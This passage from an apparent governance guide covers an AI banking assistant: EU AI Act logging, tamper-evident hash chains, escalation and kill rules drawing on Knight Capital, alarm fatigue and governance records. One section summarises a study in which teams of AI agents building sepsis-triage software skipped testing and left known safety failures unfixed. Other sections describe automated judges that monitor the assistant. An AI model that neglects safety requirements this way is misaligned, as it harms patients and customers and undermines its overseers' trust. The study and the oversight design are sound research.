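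The limit on control could be a problem for a bank that buys a high-risk system, because the provider might hold the record of each call to the model while the bank holds the record of each action on an account. Both could comply fully and still be unable to match their records. Article 13 helps somewhat, because the provider's instructions must explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. But the bank would still want a contract that requires a shared identifier and gives the bank access to the provider's entries.

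Harm can also take longer than six months to discover. Under the EU's current payment services directive, customers generally have up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment. If the assistant blocked the wrong card and the thief used the other one, the customer could make a valid claim long after the minimum retention period for logs had ended. Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an authority could have a thorough description of the system but no record of what it did on the day in question.

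### The two draft standards

Standards bodies are writing two documents to add the detail that Article 12 of the AI Act leaves out. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that ISO/IEC 24970 is the international technical specification, while the European prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to the Act.

The ISO draft groups the triggers for logging into three classes:

- Operation covers software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and the outcomes of those requests. In the bank, a customer's request to block a card would be one.
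- Automated monitoring covers signs of an attack, unwanted bias, drift or inputs outside the system's intended domain. The bank's automated judge could trigger an entry when it flags a refusal.
- Human oversight covers manual interventions and audits, such as a staff member taking over a conversation.

A bank that logged only errors, alerts and interventions would miss cases where its assistant politely but wrongly refuses a refund, because no software fails, the input looks normal and nobody steps in. The bank can capture these refusals only by logging every request and its outcome, which the draft includes under operation.

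iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, a European draft, defines an "event" to include an expected change that does not occur. If the assistant never asks how a payment came about, that is an event, and the bank could log it with a yes-or-no field. The draft also defines traceability under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was working, in enough detail to check that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

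How much traceability a provider needs depends on the hazard. The draft has providers answer questions about each hazardous situation, and certain answers bring extra requirements. If the harm is irreversible, for example, the provider must keep logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. This seems better than a fixed number of months because it ties retention to how long the harm stays hidden. If a bank wrongly refused a customer who could miss the deadline for a claim, it would have to keep the conversation at least until that deadline had passed.

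However, the draft defines harm more narrowly than the bank does. It covers injury to health and interference with fundamental rights, and counts property damage only when it can lead to one of those, so a lost refund might not qualify. The bank can still apply the same retention rule to its own list of hazards.

Neither standard was final in the summer of 2026. In June, Smith reported that the ISO text had reached its final draft and the European one had gone to enquiry, the stage where national standards bodies comment and vote. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, still listed both as under development in July. The iTeh Standards catalogue gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18229-1.

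CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets the European bodies skip the final formal vote on AI Act standards if the enquiry goes well. They would then address the enquiry comments in the next version, so the first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers who follow a published standard can be presumed to comply with the matching requirements only after the Commission has checked the standard against the Act and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, a bank can use the drafts as checklists but can't rely on them as a legal defence.

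### What an organisation cannot know before launch

The ISO draft's introduction says that "real-world needs often emerge only after deployment" and that nobody can fully know what is important to log until the system is running, which seems to count against planning logs in advance. An event's relevance can also shift as users, conditions and other AI systems change. The draft gives no data for this, but it is plausible. For example, a bank that had never thought about partners who control a customer's account would be unlikely to have a log field for them.

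Although the remark is a good reason to revise logs, it doesn't justify delaying them. The bank can work out some information later from what it already has. For example, if it keeps the conversations, it can search six months of them for signs of a controlling partner as soon as somebody thinks of the problem. Other information is lost unless the software records it immediately, such as which version of the refund rules the assistant read, what the card list looked like at that moment or which permissions applied. Before launch, the bank can check whether it could recover each item later from other records, and it should log any item it couldn't recover, even if nobody has a use for it yet.

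Storage is unlikely to be a problem. Even at a generous estimate of 50 kilobytes per conversation, the bank's 200,000 conversations take up about 10 gigabytes a month. The draft also warns that logging adds complexity and can slow a system down, but the risk to privacy is a bigger drawback than either.

Both drafts leave room to revise which events are logged. The European draft has a clause on continually reassessing the choice, and the ISO draft requires the technical documentation to explain and justify the criteria behind it. The bank should also record each change to its logging as an event. If the card check started writing to the log in May, a chart would show no near misses for April even if some had occurred.

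Under the ISO draft, the documentation should also specify what happens when logging fails, for instance because storage is full. The bank could let the assistant keep answering general questions during a failure but send card blocks and disputes to staff. Blocking a stolen card can't wait for the log to recover, and staff can keep their own record of it.

### Detecting changes to a log

An auditor has to know that nobody has altered the log since the event. An engineer who caused a fault may have the motive and the password to change an entry. Securities firms have long had to follow special rules on preventing tampering, but any organisation can make changes detectable with a hash chain.

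A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly find a second text that matches. In a chain, each fingerprint depends on the one before:

hash of entry *n* = H(text of entry *n* + hash of entry *n* − 1)

The table uses three entries from the near miss, with invented four-character hashes. Real ones are commonly 64 characters long.

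| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Hash after someone alters entry 2 and recalculates the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer asks for a block on the travel card | 7c2e | 7c2e |
| 2 | Assistant tries to block the card ending 4471 | 19ab | 8f33 |
| 3 | Card check stops the block | e05d | 52c0 |

1. The software writes entry 1 and calculates its hash, 7c2e.
2. It stores 7c2e in entry 2 and calculates a hash from both, 19ab. It does the same for entry 3, which gives e05d.
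3. Every hour, the bank sends the latest hash to someone outside the engineers' control, such as its external auditor. The auditor now holds e05d but has seen none of the customer's words.
4. Later, an engineer changes entry 2 to show that the assistant chose the right card. The hash of entry 2 becomes 8f33, but entry 3 still contains 19ab, so the chain is broken.
5. To hide this, the engineer recalculates entry 3 as well. The chain is consistent again, but it now ends in 52c0 and the auditor has e05d.

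The hash outside the bank is essential because, without it, anyone who can rewrite the whole log can produce a new chain with no visible fault. The interval between deposits also matters. An engineer who acts within the hour can change the latest entries before their hash leaves the bank, which exposes nearly 280 conversations on average.

For long logs, engineers often arrange the hashes in a tree instead of a single chain. An auditor can then check one entry among 200,000 with at most 18 other hashes, without reading anybody else's conversation. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses such a tree.

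A hash chain does not show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the card check had a bug and recorded "passed" for a block it never examined, the chain would preserve the false result. The chain also cannot restore the original text after someone changes it, so the bank still needs a separate backup.

It also can't reveal an event that never reached the log. If the engineer switched off logging for ten minutes, the entries before and after the gap would still link up correctly. The bank can reduce this risk by numbering each attempted action before it runs, so that a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbers. It can also compare the log with records that the same engineers don't control, such as the card system's, which revealed 20 missing blocks in the earlier example.

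### When keeping and deleting conflict

Fraud victims may tell the assistant about their debts, their health or a violent partner. European data protection law limits how long an organisation may keep such details, and in many cases lets people demand that it erase them. A hash chain makes erasure harder, because deleting an entry breaks the chain.

One solution is to keep the customer's words outside the chain. Each entry contains a hash of the words mixed with a secret random value, and the bank stores the words and the random value elsewhere. When it deletes both, the chain can still be verified, but nobody can use the remaining hash to test a guess at what the customer said. A new entry records who ordered the deletion and under which rule. The hash and the reference number may still count as personal data if the bank can link them to a customer, so the bank also needs a limit on how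 long it keeps them.

The bank could delete general payment questions after six months and keep other conversations for longer. If it keeps only the conversations in which a filter detected a refusal, it will delete the vague refusals that the filter missed, and the customers who received them will be the hardest to find later. It would be safer to keep every conversation about fraud until the deadline for claims has passed, with some extra time for an investigation.

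A court can override a retention schedule. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they argued that deleted chats might contain evidence. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to erase, which it normally removed within 30 days. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, but a district judge upheld the order in June. The duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep much of the data it had already saved.

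The order did not affect business customers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their chats, which is a real argument for recording less. But a bank that stored nothing could not find the customers it had misled, so it is probably better protected if it can suspend deletion for a narrow group of records. If a court or regulator asks about card blocks in March, the bank should be able to freeze those conversations, move them to separate storage with few authorised readers, and let the rest expire on time. If its software can only switch deletion on or off for everybody, the bank will have little alternative to offer a judge who is considering an order to keep everything. Its privacy notice should also not promise that deletion is always final within 30 days.

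Stored conversations can outlast the company that collected them. Character.AI, an AI companion service, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December, the company's notice *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) announced that a buyer had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says that user data will move to the buyer with the service, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. Deleting all the data instead could destroy evidence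 that bereaved families need in court.

A bank that buys its assistant faces the same risk if the supplier fails. The AI Act requires member states to arrange for a bankrupt provider's technical documentation to remain available to the authorities, but that provision does not cover the logs. The bank should therefore keep its own copy of any log entry it would need for an investigation. Its contract can require the supplier to return or delete the remaining conversations and forbid their sale, although a bankruptcy court may not enforce every term. Limiting the customer text the supplier holds makes the bank less dependent on that contract.

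## Writing escalation rules and stopping a system

The bank can keep complete logs and still fail to act on them. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million through a software fault. Its systems had sent staff 97 e-mails about the fault before the market opened, but no rule required anyone to act on them.

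### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

The fullest public account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once turned on Power Peg. Power Peg could no longer detect when it had filled a customer's order, because Knight had moved the code for that check in 2005 without retesting the rest.

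At about 8:01 a.m. an internal system began sending e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began processing customer orders that Knight had received before the opening, and it kept sending new orders for each one, however many shares it had already traded. In 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

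Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not show limits or raise alerts, and exceeding the limit did not stop the router. Engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

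The SEC found that Knight could have prevented the losses by including the e-mails in its monitoring, and that its engineers needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading, so an engineer with permission to disconnect the system before diagnosing the fault could probably have saved most of the money.

### The parts of an escalation rule

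A complete escalation rule has seven parts, and Knight lacked most of them.

| Part | What it settles | Knight on 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Which reading or event counts | Error e-mails, and a growing position in one account |
| Threshold | The value at which action is due | $2 million for the account, not displayed on the screen; none for the e-mails |
| Severity level | How urgent the problem is | None |
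| Recipient | Who has to respond | A group of staff |
| Deadline | How soon they must respond | None |
| Authority | What they may do without asking anyone | No guidance on when to disconnect |
| Default | What happens if nobody responds | The router kept trading |

The signal can be a person's report as well as a monitor's reading. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors either missed these or detected them later. If a customer tells the bank's call centre that the assistant blocked the wrong card, the employee who takes the call needs a direct way to reach the person who can switch off the assistant's ability to block cards.

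The recipient should be one person on a rota, with a named deputy. When a message goes to a group, each member can assume that somebody else is dealing with it.

For severity levels, the bank has no standard scale to adopt. Sidhu and colleagues found that the AI field has yet to develop one, so each organisation has to write its own. The bank could use three levels:

- Level 1 means that customers are being harmed now and more will follow unless someone intervenes. Someone must respond within minutes, at any hour.
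- Level 2 means that harm has occurred but is building up slowly enough for the bank to respond within a working day.
- Level 3 means that a safeguard is weakening and the bank knows of no harm yet.

Staff should set the level according to what may be happening, since confirming it can take hours, and lower the level later if the problem turns out to be small. They also need a rule for repeated failures, and Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open question whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. The bank could keep one file for each cause and raise the level as the number of affected customers grows. For a level 1 or 2 incident, someone should also check whether a legal deadline for reporting it has started.

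### Which responses should be automatic

The bank has four main responses, from the mildest to the most drastic.

| Response | What the bank does | Who starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Closer review | Staff read more conversations of the kind that raised the alarm | Software |
| Narrower permissions | The assistant prepares card blocks, but staff approve each one | Software at a fixed limit, or a duty manager at any time |
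| Return to an earlier version | Engineers restore the last complete configuration that worked | An engineer who has read the cases |
| Full stop | Staff and simpler software take over all conversations | A duty manager |

A response can be automatic if the signal is exact, a false alarm does little damage and staff can easily reverse the action. For example, the system can automatically require approval for card blocks when the confirmation step stops responding. Shutting down the whole assistant because an automated judge flagged more refusals than usual meets none of these conditions, since most of the judge's flags are wrong.

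A person needs to decide whether to return to an earlier version, because doing so only works if the new version caused the problem. Knight's engineers restored old code before they knew that it was the cause of the fault. Stopping the router would have been safer, because they could have done it without understanding the fault. Rollback comes before a full stop on the list because it interrupts less of the service, but in an emergency the bank may need to stop the system first.

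The bank can narrow the assistant's permissions in several ways. Dai and colleagues break a system's autonomy into dimensions that an organisation can measure separately, including which actions the system may take, whether it can commit to them alone and how quickly it acts. The bank could let the assistant keep blocking cards but delay each block by 60 seconds and send the customer a message with an option to cancel. Customers could then cancel blocks they hadn't asked for, but a thief would also have another minute to use the card.

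### Alerts and kill functions in EU trading rules

Automated trading has the most detailed legal rules on stopping software. The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. Several of its requirements address failures like Knight's:

- Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. At Knight's average rate of loss, five seconds cost about $850,000.
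- After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
- A firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel some and leave the rest.
- Compliance staff must always be able to reach whoever controls the kill function, or control it themselves. Risk and compliance staff need enough authority to challenge the traders.

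A firm can let through an order its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorise it. Without a procedure like this, staff who need an exception in a hurry may switch the control off.

The regulation allows more time for alerts about possible market manipulation, which can wait until the next trading day because investigators need to compare many trades. At least once a year, firms must review the surveillance system that generates these alerts, including how well it limits false alarms and missed cases.

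In February 2026 ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* for firms and national supervisors. It interprets the rules and does not amend them. A summary by the law firm CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, describes the briefing as non-binding but a clear statement of what supervisors expect. ESMA treats hard blocks, which reject an order automatically, as mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks, which warn the trader first. Firms should collect statistics on how often each control triggers and use them to judge whether it works. A firm that uses another company's algorithm must also be able to suspend trading without that company's consent. If the bank buys its assistant, it should insist on the same right.

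These rules suit the bank's card blocks better than its refusals. A trading firm can calculate an order's price and size exactly, and the bank can count blocks in the same way, but deciding whether a refusal was wrong requires a judgement about language. In both industries, the kill function can't undo completed actions. It cancels orders still waiting, but it could not have reversed Knight's 4 million completed trades. Similarly, if the bank switches off card blocks, staff still have to find and unblock the cards the assistant has already blocked by mistake.

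### Three rules for the bank

The rules below use thresholds from the bank's earlier plans. The first covers card blocks without consent, the second covers wrongly refused fraud claims, and the third covers near misses in which the assistant tried to block the wrong card.

| | Blocks without consent | Wrong refusals | Wrong-card near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Staff confirm that a card block went ahead without a clear "yes" | Monthly estimate from the specialists' sample | CUSUM total of blocks stopped by the card check |
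| Threshold | Third confirmed case in a month | Above 2% of refusals | Above 10 |
| Severity | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Recipient | Duty manager for card operations; deputy after 5 minutes | Head of fraud claims; deputy after half a working day | On-call engineer; head of card operations after 2 working hours |
| Deadline | 15 minutes, at any hour | One working day | 4 working hours |
| Authority | Switch off the assistant's card blocks | Send all refusals to staff and move people from other work to handle them | Require staff approval for card blocks; restore the previous version if the cases point to a release |
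| Default | Software switches off card blocks | Software sends all refusals to staff | Software requires staff approval for every block |

If nobody answers, each default restricts the assistant, whereas Knight's router kept running. The defaults only work if somebody is available to take over, so the rule also has to cover staffing.

The deadline for reviewing near misses is based on how long they take to read. In the earlier CUSUM example, the assistant produced 37 near misses after the rate doubled and before the alarm. At five minutes each, an engineer could read them all in about three hours.

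The threshold for wrong refusals will sometimes trigger unnecessarily. If the true rate is exactly 2%, sampling error will push the estimate above the threshold in about half of all months. The bank could wait until the whole confidence interval lies above 2%, but customers would keep losing money in the meantime. A false alarm takes up only staff time, so it seems better to act on the estimate and return refusals to the system if a larger sample shows that the rate is acceptable.

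### When there are too many flags

The rule for wrong refusals depends on a sample, but the bank also wants to find the individual customers the assistant has misled. Its automated judge flags 3,000 conversations a month. At five minutes each, checking them takes 250 hours, the work of about one and a half full-time employees. About two thirds of the flags are false, so some 166 hours are spent on conversations in which the customer received a correct answer.

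The judge finds about 1,010 real cases a month, which helps justify the reading time. Reviewers spend about 15 minutes reading for each real case, and a fraud victim may get their savings back as a result. The larger danger is that reviewers who see two false flags for every real one will stop reading carefully, especially if the bank adds similar judges for other harms.

Oil refineries and chemical plants faced this problem decades ago. In 1994, an explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. HSE's investigators found that two operators had received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. In later guidance, EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, considers an average of about one alarm every ten minutes manageable for an operator in steady conditions. It also suggests giving only about 5% of alarms the highest priority. Engineers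 in these industries now generally reserve the word "alarm" for a signal that requires someone to act promptly, and send other signals to a log or report.

Hospitals have similar difficulties. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety warnings from prescribing software. Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded more than 2.5 million monitor alarms from 461 intensive-care patients in 31 days. Nurses and researchers checked nearly 13,000 irregular-heartbeat alarms and found that about 89% were false. Many warnings are irrelevant to the patient, so an override is not necessarily a mistake. But a doctor who correctly dismisses nine warnings may dismiss the tenth out of habit, and the override rate alone cannot show whether that has happened.

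One way for the bank to reduce the load is to have a second judge check flags before staff read them. Sidhu and colleagues describe AI providers that screen traffic with fast filters and then run slower, more thorough classifiers on what those filters flag. If a second judge kept 95% of the bank's real cases and dismissed 70% of the false ones, staff would have about 1,560 flags to read, which would take 130 hours, and more than 60% of them would be correct. The second judge would also dismiss about 50 cases in which customers really were misled, so specialists should read a random sample of the dismissed flags.

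Grouping flags by cause can help even more. If 400 flags come from the same out-of-date refund rule, a specialist can read 20 of them, confirm the cause and have the bank contact everyone affected. Specialists can review the remaining flags in order of urgency, starting with those from customers who are close to the deadline for a claim or have lost the most money. The bank should also delete any alert that has never led to an action, unless it guards against something rare and severe.

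To check whether reviewers are still paying attention, the bank can mix a few refusals it knows are wrong into the queue each week. If reviewers catch 19 out of 20 in January and 14 out of 20 in June, the queue has probably become too long or too dull.

### Who is responsible

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people are less likely to step in during an emergency when others are present, an effect they call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in teams of AI agents.

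In one experiment, agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions required the software to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No software could meet both requirements, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients costs an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers compared the compromises that single agents and teams chose.

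Teams of one manager and eight programmers chose a much lower level of safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the two weakest. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to discover that it missed patients, or to fix the problem once they knew. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap.

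Srinivasan and colleagues then tried different ways of assigning responsibility. Telling every programmer they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did requiring them to escalate concerns to the manager. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points over ordinary teams, though the effect varied across models. Combining the lead with a safety specification written by the manager raised the share by 32 points and worked most reliably.

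The weak result for escalation may have two explanations. A programmer had to notice a problem before the rule took effect, and programmers in teams were less likely to look for one. The manager could also read the files but not edit them, so concerns went to someone who could not fix them directly. The study does not isolate the effect of either weakness, but the bank can easily avoid both by naming one person responsible for the safety of the whole assistant, including problems that fall between card operations, fraud claims and engineering. That person should look for failures as well as receive reports, and should be able to switch off any part of the assistant.

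The evidence is limited because all the agents ran on Claude models and were building software rather than watching a live service. In a second experiment, with a news recommender, combining the lead and the specification again worked best, but diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap. People in a bank may also behave differently from AI agents, though research on bystanders suggests a similar pattern in people.

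### Practising a stop

An organisation that has never tried its escalation rules does not know whether they work. The EU trading regulation requires firms to test their emergency contact procedures periodically, including outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in time. Every year, firms must also test their continuity plans, which have to cover the loss of staff, suppliers, data centres and critical data. Separate stress tests use twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

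The bank could start with an unannounced test alarm at three in the morning. If the duty manager takes 25 minutes to respond, the software should have switched off card blocks after 15 minutes, so the drill tests both the manager's response and the automatic shutoff. A second drill could assume that the assistant's supplier is unreachable. A third could send staff twice the usual number of stolen-card reports, since a real failure may well coincide with a wave of fraud.

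Drills can themselves cause incidents. In October 2011 Knight ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend using test data. One trading desk mistakenly kept using the data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded by restricting that system and adding a test data check to a checklist. The SEC criticised this as too narrow, because Knight did not consider whether other systems could also send erroneous orders. The bank should use test accounts and cards for its drills, and someone should confirm afterwards that live systems have stopped using them. After any failure in a drill, the owner should ask which other parts of the assistant could fail the same way.

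### Stopping when customers depend on the service

Switching a system off can itself be dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a robot that stops immediately while balancing or carrying a load may hurt someone, so the safest response depends on the task. EU trading firms must likewise be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and have a plan for the orders and positions it leaves behind.

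If the bank's assistant goes offline at night and nobody answers the phone, a thief who has just stolen a customer's card can keep spending. The bank should keep a way to block cards that does not depend on the assistant, such as a button in its app that blocks every card on the account after the customer logs in. This may block more cards than necessary, but the customer can have the others unblocked in the morning.

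How much the bank can switch off depends on how many staff it can call on:

- Card blocks come to about 133 a day, or one every 11 minutes on average. A small night team could take these over immediately.
- Refusals come to 20,000 a month. At ten minutes each, they need about 20 full-time staff, whom the bank would have to train in advance.
- All 200,000 conversations, also at ten minutes each, would need about 200 people. Few banks would keep that many in reserve, so a full stop means long queues, and the bank has to decide beforehand which customers go first.

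The rules should also cover conversations already under way. A customer who has just asked to block a card should learn whether the block went through, and a member of staff should receive the conversation so far. Otherwise the customer may leave believing the card is safe.

### Deciding when to restart

Stopping should be easier than restarting. One duty manager can switch off the assistant's card blocking alone, because a mistaken stop only wastes some staff time. The bank could require two people to turn it back on: the head of card operations and someone from risk management who does not depend on the assistant's commercial success. Managers under pressure from long queues will be tempted to restart as soon as the alarm stops, but an alarm about card blocks will stop whether or not the problem is fixed, because the assistant is no longer blocking cards.

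Before restarting, engineers should be able to reproduce the failure in a simulated system and show that their fix prevents it. They also need enough tests. Suppose the confirmation step has to stop at least 97.5% of card blocks without consent, the standard the bank set before launch. If the step stops every one of *n* planted attempts, the bank can be 95% confident that it meets the standard once

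0.975^*n* ≤ 0.05

This requires 119 attempts without a miss. If a model update makes the assistant attempt blocks without consent more often, so that the step has to stop 99% of them, the number rises to 299. Passing 20 tests would be very weak evidence that a fix works.

The bank also has to clear any work the assistant left unfinished. If 30 requests for card blocks were waiting when it stopped, staff will have dealt with them by other means, and some customers will already have new cards. Engineers should cancel the old requests so that the assistant does not carry them out when it restarts.

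The assistant can then return in stages, as it did at launch, starting with 1% of customers, while staff read every card block. If the engineers never find the cause, passing the tests is weaker evidence, because they may not have recreated the conditions that produced the failure. In that case, the bank could let the assistant answer questions again but keep requiring staff approval for card blocks until the engineers can explain the failure.

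## Keeping internal governance records

Suppose engineers never explained a failure, and a year later staff are still approving every card block. A new manager wants to drop the approvals because customers wait ten minutes for them. The log records who changed the setting and when, but not why. Without a governance record of the decision, the manager could easily remove the safeguard while the fault is still there.

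### The records in order

The bank needs about eight kinds of governance record, which usually arise in this order:

| Record | Who writes it | Who may challenge it | What it points to | What makes it worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Manager who runs the service | Internal audit | The system's log and indicators | Nobody updates it, or it omits pilots |
| Risk assessment | Team that builds or buys the system | A reviewer who had no part in building it | An indicator for each hazard | The team copies it from another system |
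| Launch approval | Secretary of the risk committee | Any member, in writing | Versions, test results and the readings that would reopen it | The secretary writes it after launch or leaves out objections |
| Accepted risk | Manager who answers for the harm | Risk management | The indicator that would show the risk growing | It has no owner or no expiry date |
| Exception | Person who wants to depart from a rule | Owner of the rule | Log entries for each use of the exception | It renews itself |
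| Change record | Engineer who makes the change | A second engineer, and owners of the risks it affects | Old and new versions, and indicators before and after | It describes everything as a "minor update" |
| Incident review | Someone outside the team involved | Staff who were there | Log entries, alarm times and earlier approvals | It blames "human error", or its actions have no owner |
| Report to senior management | Person responsible for the assistant's safety | Internal audit | All indicators, including any that nobody could calculate | It contains only good news |

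The inventory comes first because nobody can assess a system they don't know about. Banks already keep similar lists of their statistical models. Staff may not realise that pilots and new features in software the bank already owns belong in the inventory. Internal audit should therefore compare it with invoices and the list of programs that can act on accounts.

For the risk assessment, the bank could borrow headings from the international standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2025). They include the conditions of use, the people the system affects, its possible failures and foreseeable misuse. If a hazard has no indicator, the bank should record this in the assessment so that the committee knows it won't be able to monitor that hazard.

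An accepted risk is a known weakness that the bank has decided to tolerate. An exception temporarily lets someone break one of the bank's rules, for example by skipping silent running for an update that stops an active fraud. Both should lapse on a fixed date unless someone signs them again, because the person who approved them may have left and the reasons may no longer hold.

Even a small change can need a record, since deleting one line from the prompt can alter how the assistant asks for consent. The bank could require a record of a few lines for every change to the model, prompt, refund rules, permissions or safeguards, and a full assessment for changes that affect an accepted risk.

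Staff will probably use AI to draft some of these documents. In its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, the National Archives tells US agencies that relying on AI output in a decision may create an official record, though using AI does not in itself create one. The bank could apply the same principle by keeping any AI summary the committee relied on, along with the signed decision.

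### A launch decision for the bank

Later records refer back to the launch approval, so it deserves the most care. The example below is for the release to the first 1% of customers and uses invented results.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | L-01, signed on 5 October 2026 for release on 12 October |
| Decision | Release to 1% of customers, with power to block cards and open disputes; each expansion needs a new decision |
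| Decision-maker and owner | The chair of the risk committee decides; the head of customer service owns the result |
| Versions | Model 4.0, prompt 9, configuration 61 |
| Evidence | In silent running, specialists found 19 of the assistant's 1,000 refusals wrong, and 20 of 1,000 by staff; the confirmation step stopped 990 of 1,000 planted blocks without consent |
| Reasons | Refusals are about as accurate as those by staff; the confirmation step exceeds its 97.5% standard; staff can take over within an hour |
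| Alternative considered | Another month of silent running, which would not show how customers react |
| Dissent | The head of fraud claims wanted staff to deliver every refusal, because customers may give up when software says no |
| Reply to dissent | Specialists will read every refusal within one working day and call customers who had a wrong answer |
| Accepted risk | R-04: the confirmation step accepts a "yes" to a question that doesn't name the card. The prompt tells the assistant to name it, and the card check stops mismatches. Owner: head of card operations. Expires 31 January 2027 |
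| Readings that reopen the decision | Nine or more wrong refusals in a month; one confirmed card block without consent; refused customers give up at least 1.5 times as often as those whom staff refuse; specialists miss the one-day deadline for more than 5% of refusals |
| Review | 12 January 2027, whatever the readings |

The first two limits suit the small number of cases at this stage. With about 200 refusals and 40 attempted card blocks a month, a system exactly at the bank's tolerances of 2% and 0.05% would reach each limit by chance in only about 2% of months. If 6% of refusals were wrong, the system would reach the first limit in about 85% of months.

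The third reading comes from the dissent of the head of fraud claims, who predicted that customers would give up. The committee disagreed but agreed to measure whether they did. This is more useful than noting "concerns" in the minutes, because the bank will find out who was right. If the decision is reopened, the committee must decide again within, say, five working days. The escalation rules still apply, and staff may already have taken over some work under them.

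### How an auditor tests the records

An auditor can pick an incident and trace it back to the approval. One such incident is the near miss of 12 March 2027, when a customer reported a stolen travel card and the assistant tried to block their debit card.

1. The log entry gives the prompt version, 23, and the approval for it, A-107.
2. A-107 is a change record. To make replies shorter, the lead engineer had removed the instruction to name the card. The engineer had tested refusals but not card blocks, and had approved the change alone.
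3. The launch decision leads to accepted risk R-04, which relied on that instruction. R-04 had expired 40 days before the near miss and nobody had renewed it. By then the assistant served almost a hundred times as many customers as when the bank accepted the risk.

The card check caught the mistake, so someone reviewing only the software might have concluded that everything worked. The trace shows that the bank had removed one of its two safeguards without noticing.

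The auditor should also pick an approval and trace it forward to the indicators. For each indicator in L-01, the auditor checks that the bank measured it from the first day, recalculates one month's figure from the raw log, and looks for a response each time the figure crossed its limit. Suppose the figures for customers who give up stopped in December, when the analyst who produced them left, and the committee still expanded the assistant to 10% of customers in January. The paperwork would look complete even though the committee had, without deciding to, dropped the only test of the dissent.

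An auditor can find actions that nobody properly approved by tracing each action back to its approval, and can trace approvals forward to find any that nobody followed up. The auditor should pick changes at random from the software's own list of releases, because a file of approvals leaves out changes that nobody approved. If 10% of changes lack a proper record, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them.

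Backdated approvals are harder to spot, and they misrepresent what the committee knew at launch. A record written after the event can still be useful if it carries its real date. The bank can guard against backdating by adding the hash of each signed decision to its log before the release.

### What the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 require

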